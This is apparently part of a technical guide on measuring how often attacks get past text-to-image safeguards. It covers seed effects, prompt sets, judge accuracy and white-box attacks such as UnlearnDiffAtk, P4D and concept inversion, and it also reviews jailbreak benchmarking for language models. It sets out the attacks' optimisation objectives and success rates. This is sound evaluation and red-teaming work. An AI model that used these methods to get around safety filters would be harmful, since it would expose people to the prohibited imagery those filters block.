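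Adding prompts shrinks the margin of error more than generating extra pictures from the same prompts does. Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so four pictures from each of 100 prompts give a less precise estimate of the success rate than one picture from each of 400.

### Fixed and varied seeds

A seed is a number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. With the same prompt, seed and settings, a diffusion model should produce the same picture. Fixing the seed makes a test repeatable and lets testers compare two safeguards on the same starting noise. Testers can also run a prompt with several seeds to see whether it works generally or only with one pattern of noise.

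*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of text-to-video filters, found that luck can account for most of an attack's measured success. Its attack tried several candidate prompts for each target and kept the best. The chosen prompts succeeded for 46.7% of 60 targets on the seed used to choose them, but their success rate on four new seeds was 7.5%, barely above the 5.3% for direct requests with no attack. The best-of-N formula explains the gap. If each candidate has a 7.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37% with six candidates and 64% with 13.

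Whether 46.7% is misleading depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a single prohibited clip needs only one lucky seed, so the rate for the whole search is relevant, provided that the direct request gets the same number of tries in the comparison. For an attacker who plans to reuse or share the winning prompt, the relevant rate is 7.5%. To measure that rate, a tester has to choose prompts on one set of seeds and score them on another.

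Some attacks find prompts that work on many seeds. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), the paper that introduced P4D, took prompts found with one seed and retested them on ten others. On average, more than seven of the ten seeds gave unsafe pictures against ESD, and nearly all of them did against the two strongest settings of SLD.

### Rates before and after the attack

An erased model may still draw the erased subject when someone simply asks for it. Counting those cases as successes overstates the attack's effect. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the attack success rate (ASR) in two. "Pre-ASR" is the share of prompts that succeed without an attack, and "post-ASR" is the share that succeed only with one. The two add up to the ASR, but a reader could easily mistake "post-ASR" for the total after the attack. The paper also states that a higher pre-ASR signifies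 robustness, although its own definition implies the opposite.

The table applies this to UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang, Jia and colleagues' white-box attack. The last column gives the success rate a tester would report after removing the prompts that already worked without the attack, which is the share of the remaining prompts that the attack made successful.

| Erased model and subject | Prompts | Before the attack | After the attack | Added by the attack | Share of the remaining prompts that the attack broke |
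|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 142 | 20.4% | 76.1% | 55.6 points | 69.9% |
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 2% | 32% | 30 points | 30.6% |
| UCE, Van Gogh's style | 50 | 62% | 94% | 32 points | 84.2% |

The attack on Van Gogh's style succeeded on 16 of the 19 prompts where UCE had worked without an attack, but on only 15 of the 49 where ESD had. It still added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate against each defence, because UCE had already failed on the other 31 of the 50 prompts. The number of points added can hide a weak defence, because an attack can't add failures on prompts where the defence already fails.

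Zhang, Jia and colleagues kept the original seed for each prompt. When they drew new seeds without changing the prompts, ESD failed on 14.0% of the nudity prompts, so new seeds alone can't explain the 76.1%.

Jin and colleagues' table of attack results has no row for unmodified prompts, which makes PGJ's 5.75% hard to interpret. In their separate test of prompt filters, GPT-4o-mini caught an average of 83% of ordinary harmful prompts across the same eight categories. At that rate, about 67 of the 400 original prompts would have passed the prompt filter unmodified, and some of those might have produced harmful pictures that the image filter missed. It is therefore unclear whether PGJ's 23 successes are more or fewer than the original prompts would have achieved.

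Erasure research also uses measures that involve no filters or attacker. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) define the concept reproduction rate as the percentage of generated pictures in which an object detector finds the erased concept. They erased everyday classes such as airplanes and generated 150 pictures per class, using five prompt templates with 30 seeds each. ESD reduced the rate from 96.1% in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 26.5%. Without the original model's rate, a reader couldn't tell a successful erasure from a subject that the generator draws badly or the detector often misses.

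Kim and Qi give a similar formula, which they call "Erasure Success Rate". It counts the images in which a classifier still detects the erased concept, so a lower rate means better erasure, although the name suggests the opposite.

### What language-model tests show about scoring

Language-model researchers have studied these choices more closely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. The first method, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to judge whether each response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

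Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B. They ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the final responses from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

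Qwen3-30B was not always stricter than the classifier. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a story, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3-30B. Without human reference labels, the disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

Changing how many attempts each attack was allowed also reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrote requests scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32% with a single response. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Because the number of searches and the number of responses both changed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

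They also sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2, without using any attack, and sampled 100 responses to each. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of the scoring methods. With 100, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under keyword matching, 50% under Qwen3-30B, and about 42% in an informal check by hand.

The exact percentages have little bearing on image generators. The models were small, nobody repeated the full experiment, and Qwen3-30B helped run some of the attacks it later scored. The scoring criteria don't carry over well either, because harmful advice has to be specific and correct to be of use, while a prohibited picture can be harmful simply because it exists.

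The lesson about refusals also applies to images. Keyword matching is the text equivalent of a bypass rate, since both count what the safeguards failed to stop without checking the output. PGJ's drop from 51.75% to 5.75% shows the same effect in images. Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of image attacks. In Zhang, Jia and colleagues' tests of Van Gogh's style on ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk scored 32% and P4D 30% when the style had to be the classifier's first guess, but P4D scored 78% and UnlearnDiffAtk 76% when it only had to be in the top three. The tests used 50 prompts, so each lead is a difference of one prompt.

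As with language models, the number of attempts affects the success rate, because each new seed gives an image generator another chance to produce a harmful picture. An attack that generates 20 pictures per request should therefore be compared with sending the unmodified request 20 times. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would record a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 independent tries at each, even if every output were harmless.

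An attack's success rate can also depend on its settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine configurations of a language-model attack called PAIR. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration had a success rate of 69%, while the average was 39.7%. Yet 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one of three versions that differed only in their instructions. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three kinds of figure. For an image generator, the best figure applies to an attacker who knows which settings to use, the average to one who picks at random, and the combined figure to one who tries everything. However, the combined figure includes extra attempts, so some of the gain might come from repetition rather than varied settings.

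### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, a tester has to state what counts as success, which requests the test represents, what access and resources the attacker has, and how repeated attempts combine into one result. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to. A rate can fail this condition if the prompts labelled harmful aren't harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one system's outputs than on the other's.

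Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own language-model attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if a response chosen from 392 was harmful, while the older attack had only one response. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified prompts and got a success rate of 83%. Another group had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge.

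Attack success rates measured with the same procedure may still not be comparable. If a developer trained one system on the test prompts, the test is no longer valid for that system. A higher rate for violence than for nudity also doesn't show that a generator is weaker on violence, because the violence prompts may be harder to block. That comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts were representative samples of what users request.

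Chouldechova and colleagues wrote their framework for attacks made through prompts and left out those that need a model's weights. The same conditions still explain why two of the image results above can't be compared directly:

| | PGJ | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5.75% | 76.1% |
| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a prompt filter and an image filter | ESD-protected Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no filters |
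| Requests | 400 in eight categories | 142 about nudity |
| Attacker's access | Black-box | White-box |
| Judge | GPT-4o | NudeNet |
| Rate without an attack | Not reported | 20.4% |

Any of the differences in the table could account for part of the 70-point gap, so the gap doesn't show that filters protect better than erasure, or that white-box attacks are 13 times as effective as black-box ones. To compare the safeguards, a tester would have to run the same attacks on both systems, with the same requests, budget and judge, and check that the judge is equally accurate on each.

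Some claims can be tested without calculating a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often attack a system only to find out whether a failure is possible. If a developer says that a model can no longer draw a subject, one confirmed picture of that subject disproves the claim.

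## Choosing test prompts and judging the images

Two testers who apply the same definition of success to the same safeguard can report very different success rates because they sent different prompts or used different judges. Some popular prompt sets contain many harmless prompts, and on some generators a popular judge misses more than 90% of prohibited images.

### I2P and its relabelling

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), released with SLD in 2023, is a standard prompt set for testing safeguards. Its 4,703 prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and harassment, and all come from Lexica, a search site for AI-generated images and their prompts.

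Annotators who relabelled I2P for Jin and colleagues moved 1,708 prompts (36.3%) to a category for prompts that were safe or unrelated to image safety, and another 1,651 (35.1%) to copyright, which I2P hadn't covered. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labelled harassment from 13.3% to 0.1%. Only 862 prompts, fewer than one in five, still counted as harmful when copyright and disinformation were excluded.

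Harmless prompts make a safeguard look better than it is. If the harmless 36.3% of prompts never produced a prohibited picture and the rest always did, a safeguard that did nothing would appear to stop 36.3% of attempts. Wrong labels also distort the results for each category. A tester who used I2P's original "sexual" prompts to test for nudity would mostly be using prompts that the annotators did not put in that category.

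The other prompts can still be useful despite the relabelling. Jin and colleagues were choosing prompts to test prompt filters, which check only the text, but a prompt that reads as harmless can still produce a prohibited picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that 32.0% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts were risky. Running the same prompts through the unprotected generator shows how many of them produce prohibited pictures when there is no defence.

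Prompt sets other than I2P also include harmless prompts. Jin and colleagues relabelled 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from seven sources and set aside 36.8% of them as safe or irrelevant. The share was 74% for prompts from the forum 4chan and 55% for those from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. They set aside none of the 200 prompts released with SneakyPrompt, but all of those were sexual.

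### Finer categories in T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented their own prompt set at the AAAI conference in 2026. They read the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies and drew up six categories of risk with 14 subcategories. Violence, for example, has one subcategory for weapons and conflict and another for bloody content, and copyright has one for logos and another for cartoon characters.

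The researchers started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them clearly, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o then assigned the categories, and people checked them. They then ran the prompts on two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those whose pictures didn't show the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts, each with a written note of what makes its pictures risky. About 74% of the pictures from these prompts were risky, compared with 32% of those from I2P prompts.

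The last filtering step guarantees part of that gain, since it kept only prompts that had already worked. It also complicates comparisons between generators. Stable Diffusion 3 produced a risky image for 92.3% of the prompts and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 79.0%, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models are riskier. But Stable Diffusion 3 was used in choosing the prompts. HiDream, a strong model that wasn't used to choose them, scored 90.3%, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

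Keyword filters also catch clearly worded prompts more easily, because the words they look for are more likely to appear. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a keyword filter cut the share of prompts that produced a risky image from 79.0% to 11.9%. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a list of forbidden words caught only 16% of harmful prompts. The prompts matter here, but so do the lists, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs for the categories in their own set. Either result alone would therefore be misleading about keyword filters in general.

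Which defence performs best can depend on the categories. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a risky picture in at least one of two tries, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for three erasure methods applied to it.

| | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% |
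| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% |

A tester who tried only pornography would pick TRCE. On the other three categories MACE is well ahead.

### Why so many tests use nudity

Despite this, nudity is the usual test case. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on automated attacks against hosted generators, uses it for the main comparison because every service tested prohibits it and people agree about it more than about other categories. Whether a picture shows graphic violence, for example, can depend on whether a red liquid is blood, and the surrounding objects don't always make that clear. Nudity also has ready-made detectors and plenty of existing prompts.

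Good results on nudity may be a poor guide to results on other subjects, because developers seem to have worked on nudity most. PixArt, an open model, produced a risky image for 20.8% of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' explicit pornography prompts but 92.8% of their prompts about weapons and conflict.

The law is another reason. Child sexual abuse images are among the worst things a generator could produce, and in most cases a tester can't lawfully check whether it does. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime even when AI made them. There is no general exception for safety research. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography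 or intimate images of people who hadn't consented, or ran a significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards against these images failed.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, which covers all three kinds of image. The power has been in force since June 29, 2026, but before anyone can rely on the defence, ministers have to make the regulations, Parliament has to approve them, and the tester has to get an authorisation, which can carry conditions and fees. Anyone testing whether retraining could undo a safeguard against child abuse images also needs an authorisation to rely on the defence, because the Act makes it an offence to adapt or possess a model optimised to make them.

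Testers without authorisation can use nude images of fictional adults instead. These give only indirect evidence, because a generator could block adult nudity well but abuse images badly, or the reverse.

### Kinds of judge

NudeNet is a small neural network that detects exposed body parts. It is popular in research on concept erasure because it is free and fast and returns the same answer every time, but it detects only nudity. Q16, a broader classifier built on CLIP, classifies pictures by whether they are generally inappropriate. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written rule and returns a score with a reason, so a tester can change the rule without training anything. Human annotators are the usual reference for all of these, but they are slow, disagree with each other, and have to look at distressing pictures.

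A classifier that sounds general may detect only some kinds of unsafe content. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used Q16 and a CLIP-based NSFW detector as image filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The NSFW detector cut the success rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2% but barely changed the rate for bloody content, which went from 67.6% to 67.0%. Q16 cut the rate for bloody content to 18.0% but only reduced the rate for pornography to 83.4%. Neither filter stopped many cartoon characters. A tester who used either one as the only judge would report most violations in some categories as safe.

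For their own scoring, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave a small vision-language model the note attached to each prompt and asked whether the picture contained what the note described. The model's average accuracy was 91.8%. This method needs a note for every prompt, and it can miss harmful content that the note doesn't mention.

### Checking judges against people

A single accuracy figure hides which mistakes a judge makes. Precision is the share of the flagged pictures that really break the rule, and recall is the share of the rule-breaking pictures that the judge flags:

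$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

*TP* counts the violations the judge flagged, *FP* the harmless pictures it flagged and *FN* the violations it missed.

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured precision and recall for the judges that earlier attack papers had used. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures from several generators as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and counted only the last as a violation. They then compared the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google vision-language model, which they gave detailed written criteria. Each cell shows precision, then recall, on nudity.

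| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| InternVL2 (vision-language model) | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| CLIP-NSFW (classifier) | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.77 |
| Q16 (classifier) | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| NudeNet (nudity detector) | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

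NudeNet detected only 8% of the violations from DALL·E 3, but 55% of those from Leonardo.ai, a much more permissive service. This is probably because a strict service has already removed the obvious nudity, leaving violations that are hard for a simple detector to catch.

High recall alone is weak evidence that a detector works well. One detector from ART, an earlier automated testing tool, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.28 on the DALL·E 3 pictures. Since 28% of those pictures were violations, a judge that flagged every picture would get the same scores.

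Gemini had an advantage in this comparison because Kharlapenko and colleagues chose its score threshold using human labels, while the other judges kept the thresholds from earlier papers. On a set of 582 sexual-content pictures, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39. Some other commercial models did about as well as Gemini on the same pictures, but others were unusable because GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. A tester who counted those refusals as "harmless" would greatly understate the attack's success rate.

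The human labels aren't perfect either. Kharlapenko and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If chance would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that people agreed 75% of the time. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. On DALL·E 3, it was lower for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, ranging from 0.38 for self-injury to 0.24 for hate.

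Some of this disagreement may come from the method, since the annotators got very little guidance and no detailed rubric. But the disagreement still limits what any judge can achieve, because when people disagree about a borderline picture, a judge's "mistake" may only be a different reading of the rule.

### What happened when earlier attacks were rescored

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three attack methods that train a language model to write attack prompts. They used judges like those in the original papers, then scored the same outputs with Gemini. They ran two of the methods on a test system they built from an open FLUX.2 model and OpenAI's moderation filters at a lenient setting, and the third on DALL·E 3.

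| Attack | Target | Success under the original type of judge | Success under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | FLUX.2 system | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style training | FLUX.2 system | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 pictures in 990 calls (0.3%) |

The last row exaggerates the fall because the unit changes from prompts to pictures. If the three pictures came from three different prompts, the rate per prompt would be 9%, still far below 52%. The judge for that 52% was NudeNet. Its precision on DALL·E 3 looks respectable in the calibration table, but that figure was calculated from very few pictures and doesn't measure precision on pictures from an attack that had trained against NudeNet.

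These images came from reruns of the attacks, not from the published experiments. The team had no code for FGPI and lacked the exact prompts from RPG-RT's DALL·E 3 test, so the original attacks may have done better. Judging doesn't explain every failure. In the team's reproductions, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and a newer attack called MACPrompt succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts against local models, close to the published figures. On DALL·E 3 they scored 0%, whether their own judges or people assessed the images, so these three failed because of the change of target.

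### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose a tester generates 500 pictures and 48 of them, or 9.6%, break the rule. Using the DALL·E 3 figures for Gemini, the judge finds 70% of the violations, or about 34. If 67% of its flags are correct, it flags about 50 pictures, which gives a measured rate of 10%. This is close to the true rate only because about 17 false alarms offset about 14 misses. NudeNet has the same precision but finds only about 4 violations, so it flags about 6 pictures, which gives a measured rate of 1.15%.

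If the tester knows the judge's precision and recall on these pictures, the correction is simple:

$$\text{true rate}=\text{measured rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Gemini, this gives 10% × 0.67 / 0.70, or 9.6%. For NudeNet, 1.15% × 0.67 / 0.08 also gives 9.6%, but this estimate is far less reliable because NudeNet misses nearly all violations. The published figures imply that it found 4 of the 53 in the DALL·E 3 sample. A 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from about 3% to 18%, so the corrected rate could be anything from about 4% to 26%.

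The correction also assumes that precision stays the same from one set of pictures to another, which it usually doesn't. A judge has more chances to raise false alarms when more of the pictures are harmless. Let *π* be the true share of violations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless pictures that the judge flags. Then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

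The calibration data fit this well. The published counts imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless images from each of the three generators below, but its precision fell as violations became rarer.

| Generator | Share of pictures that were violations | Gemini's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 53% | 0.87 |
| DALL·E 3 | 28% | 0.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro 1 | 16% | 0.51 |

In the worked example, only 9.6% of the pictures are violations, compared with 28% in the DALL·E 3 sample. If Gemini still flags 13% of harmless pictures, about 60 of its 93 flags are false alarms. The measured violation rate is then 19%, when the true rate is about 10%, and precision drops to 0.36. If the true rate were 1%, the measured rate would be about 14%, and 95% of the flags would be wrong.

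A safer correction uses the false-positive rate, which depends less on how common violations are. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. With *m* as the measured rate:

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.1867-0.1324}{0.6981-0.1324}=0.096$$

Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included extra pictures with high Gemini scores in their main nudity sample, so 13% is probably too high for a generator's ordinary output, and the recall of 0.70 may be too high as well. The most dependable method is to have people label random samples from the test itself, drawn from both the pictures the judge flagged and those it passed. If people confirm 34 of the 93 flagged pictures and find violations in about 3.5% of a sample from the other 407, the estimate is 34 + 14, or 48 violations again.

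Many testers check only the images the judge flagged. This removes false alarms but doesn't find the violations the judge missed, so it gives a minimum for the attack's success rate. The human-verified success rates in *RISE* are minimums, as are its adjusted rates for violence and other categories, which multiply the judge's rate by its precision but don't divide by its recall.

### Scoring with a different judge

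An attack trained against a judge is rewarded for every picture the judge flags, rightly or wrongly. If harmless pictures that fool the judge are easier to find than pictures that break the rule, the attack will learn to produce the harmless ones. This is how curiosity-driven red-teaming could score 100% with one classifier and 0% with Gemini. Because the attack searches for the judge's mistakes, the judge's precision on ordinary pictures can overstate its precision on the attack's outputs.

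A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained the same curiosity-driven attack with Gemini as the judge, its success rate on the FLUX.2 system rose from 0% to 13.0%. But Gemini also scored the final results, so some of those successes may be scoring errors. Their own attack was also trained on Gemini's scores, and its best success rate on DALL·E 3 was 24.4% according to Gemini but 13.3% after human review.

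A defence tuned to lower NudeNet's score can do so by producing nudity that NudeNet doesn't recognise. Scoring the defence with NudeNet, as in DiSCO's evaluation, would hide this failure.

Switching to a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared Gemini with six other vision-language models, which agreed with it on 75% to 84% of the 582 pictures. That suggests the written criteria don't depend on one model's quirks, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The final score should therefore come from a judge that wasn't used in the optimisation, and people should check a sample of its verdicts on pictures from the finished attack or defence.

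## Running the white-box tests

Someone who has a model's weights can search for a prompt that defeats its safeguards, feed it a vector that no prompt would produce, delete its filters, or retrain it. These attacks require progressively more access to the system, and success means something different for each.

### Searching for prompts with gradients

UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to evaluate erased models, looks for a few tokens to add to the front of a prompt. It relies on the fact that a denoiser can also classify pictures. If a tester adds noise to a picture of a church and has the denoiser predict that noise under several prompts, the prompt with the smallest error is the model's best description of the picture. If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, the probability of prompt *c<sub>i</sub>* given picture *x* is:

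$$p(c_i\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\left(-\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_i)\right\|_2^2\right)$$

The attack takes a picture of the erased subject and looks for the prompt, *c′*, that the erased model rates as its most probable description. Calculating that probability exactly would mean comparing *c′* with every other prompt. Zhang, Jia and colleagues replace the comparison with an upper bound in which the terms for the other prompts don't depend on *c′*, so they can drop those terms. This leaves:

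$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z^{*}_t,t,c')\right\|_2^2$$

Here *z\*<sub>t</sub>* is the latent of the target picture with noise mixed in. The formula is the same loss used to train the denoiser, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the caption instead.

P4D also needs the original, unprotected model, *ε*<sub>0</sub>. It looks for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original does for the prohibited prompt *c*:

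$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon_0(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')\right\|_2^2$$

The original model learned to predict the true noise, so the two attacks have nearly the same target, which may be why their success rates are close. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 76.1% of the nudity prompts against ESD, and P4D succeeded on 69.7%. P4D did slightly better against UCE on Van Gogh's style.

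The main practical difference is that UnlearnDiffAtk needs only a picture of the subject, so a tester can use it on a protected model whose original weights are secret. Its success rate on nudity barely changed, at 73.9%, when the target pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of the version that ESD had modified.

Both attacks are slow. On one workstation graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26 minutes per prompt in the tests on harmful content, and P4D took 35. At that rate, the 142 nudity prompts alone would take UnlearnDiffAtk about 62 hours.

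The 2023 results for objects show how much the erasure method matters. Each cell gives the success rates on 50 prompts before and after the attack.

| Erased object | ESD | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% → 60% | 52% → 96% |
| Parachute | 4% → 54% | 46% → 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% → 36% | 42% → 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% → 24% | 40% → 98% |

Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the model's attention to the erased concept, failed on at least 40% of the prompts before any attack. ESD worked on nearly all of them before the attack, so the added tokens caused almost all its failures.

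A prompt that gets past a safeguard is strong evidence against the safeguard, because any user could enter the same prompt. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. Both attacks use gradients to adjust a vector, but a prompt has to consist of real tokens, so they repeatedly replace the adjusted vector with the nearest token and can miss prompts that would have worked.

A single search can miss many successful attacks. *Prompting4Debugging* (P4D) tested its attack on 361 nudity prompts that had produced unsafe images with the original model but not with ESD, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images was unsafe. P4D succeeded on 51% to 59% of the prompts at each of three prompt lengths, and on 78% when the results for all three lengths were combined.

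A safeguard can also make it harder for the search to find prompts that would get past it. With the strongest setting of SLD, one version of P4D succeeded on 25.7% of prompts when SLD's steering was on throughout. When the testers switched the steering off for the search and back on for the final pictures, the rate rose to 41.0%.

The starting noise can cause the opposite error, where a tester credits the attack with a failure that would have happened anyway. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues reran prompts that erased models had handled safely with the benchmark's fixed seed, changing only the seed. The erased concept returned in up to 55% of the new pictures, depending on the erasure method.

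UnlearnDiffAtk is still a standard test of new erasure methods. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) both use it alongside attacks with learned embeddings. Some papers run its prompts on models they weren't written for. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) used them to test erasure methods on SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster generator. UCE had erased concepts poorly under ordinary prompts, but it had the lowest or second-lowest attack success rate on three of four tasks. SAEUron did worse against the attack prompts, although it had erased concepts well under ordinary ones.

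The paper attributes this odd ranking to attacks transferring poorly between models, and calls for tests made for SDXL-Turbo. Reused prompts don't use SDXL-Turbo's gradients, so a low success rate with them is weak evidence of what a white-box attacker could do.

### Learned embeddings

A text encoder has a fixed vocabulary with one vector per token, so prompts can reach only a finite set of points in a continuous space. Someone running the model can skip the vocabulary and supply any vector, including one that matches no token. If a developer erases "Van Gogh" by changing how the model responds to particular words, other vectors may still produce the same pictures.

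In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) call their version of this attack concept inversion. They assume that the attacker has a few pictures of the subject and can read the weights but not change them. For most safeguards, the attack minimises the same denoising loss as UnlearnDiffAtk, but adjusts a free vector instead of choosing tokens. The vector then replaces the subject's name in an ordinary prompt.

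The tests covered seven safeguards on ten everyday objects, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of the original model's images.

| Safeguard | Recognised when the prompt named the object | Recognised with a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
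| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| SLD, medium setting | 23.0% | 79.5% |

On average, the rate rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. For two celebrities' faces, it rose from 8.2% to 67.1%.

The attack seems to depend mostly on knowledge already in the model's weights, although the attacker fits the vector to pictures of the subject, so the vector might carry the picture into a model that never learned it. Pham and colleagues checked this by training two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one with a digit left out. Inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. They found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion with subjects that its training data probably lacked. A careful tester would still compare the attack's result with the result for a subject missing from the training data, instead of with zero.

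Pham and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their attack can "fully" circumvent all seven methods. With Forget-Me-Not, the rate for churches and English springer spaniels was 0% before and after the attack. The method may have removed those objects, damaged the model, or only defeated this particular search. Zhang, Jia and colleagues' version of Forget-Me-Not drew churches for 52% of prompts without any attack, so an erasure method's name isn't enough to identify the model a team tested.

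In theory, learned embeddings give a bound on the risk from every possible prompt. Meng and colleagues write the overall chance that a model produces the erased concept *e* as an average over all prompts *c*, weighted by how often people use each one. An average can't exceed its largest term:

$$P(e)=\sum_{c}p(c)\,P(e\mid c)\ \le\ \max_{c}P(e\mid c)$$

Every token has a vector, so the worst vector produces the concept at least as often as the worst prompt. If a tester could find that vector and show that it almost never produced the concept, the same would be true of every prompt.

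However, no search can prove that it has found the worst vector. In *Prompting4Debugging*, two searches over free vectors succeeded on 13% and 28% of prompts against ESD, while the matching searches restricted to real tokens succeeded on 51% and 47%. The free vectors include every token's vector, so the best of them must do at least as well, but these searches didn't find it. A failed inversion therefore doesn't show that the concept is gone from the weights, although a successful one is good evidence that it is still there.

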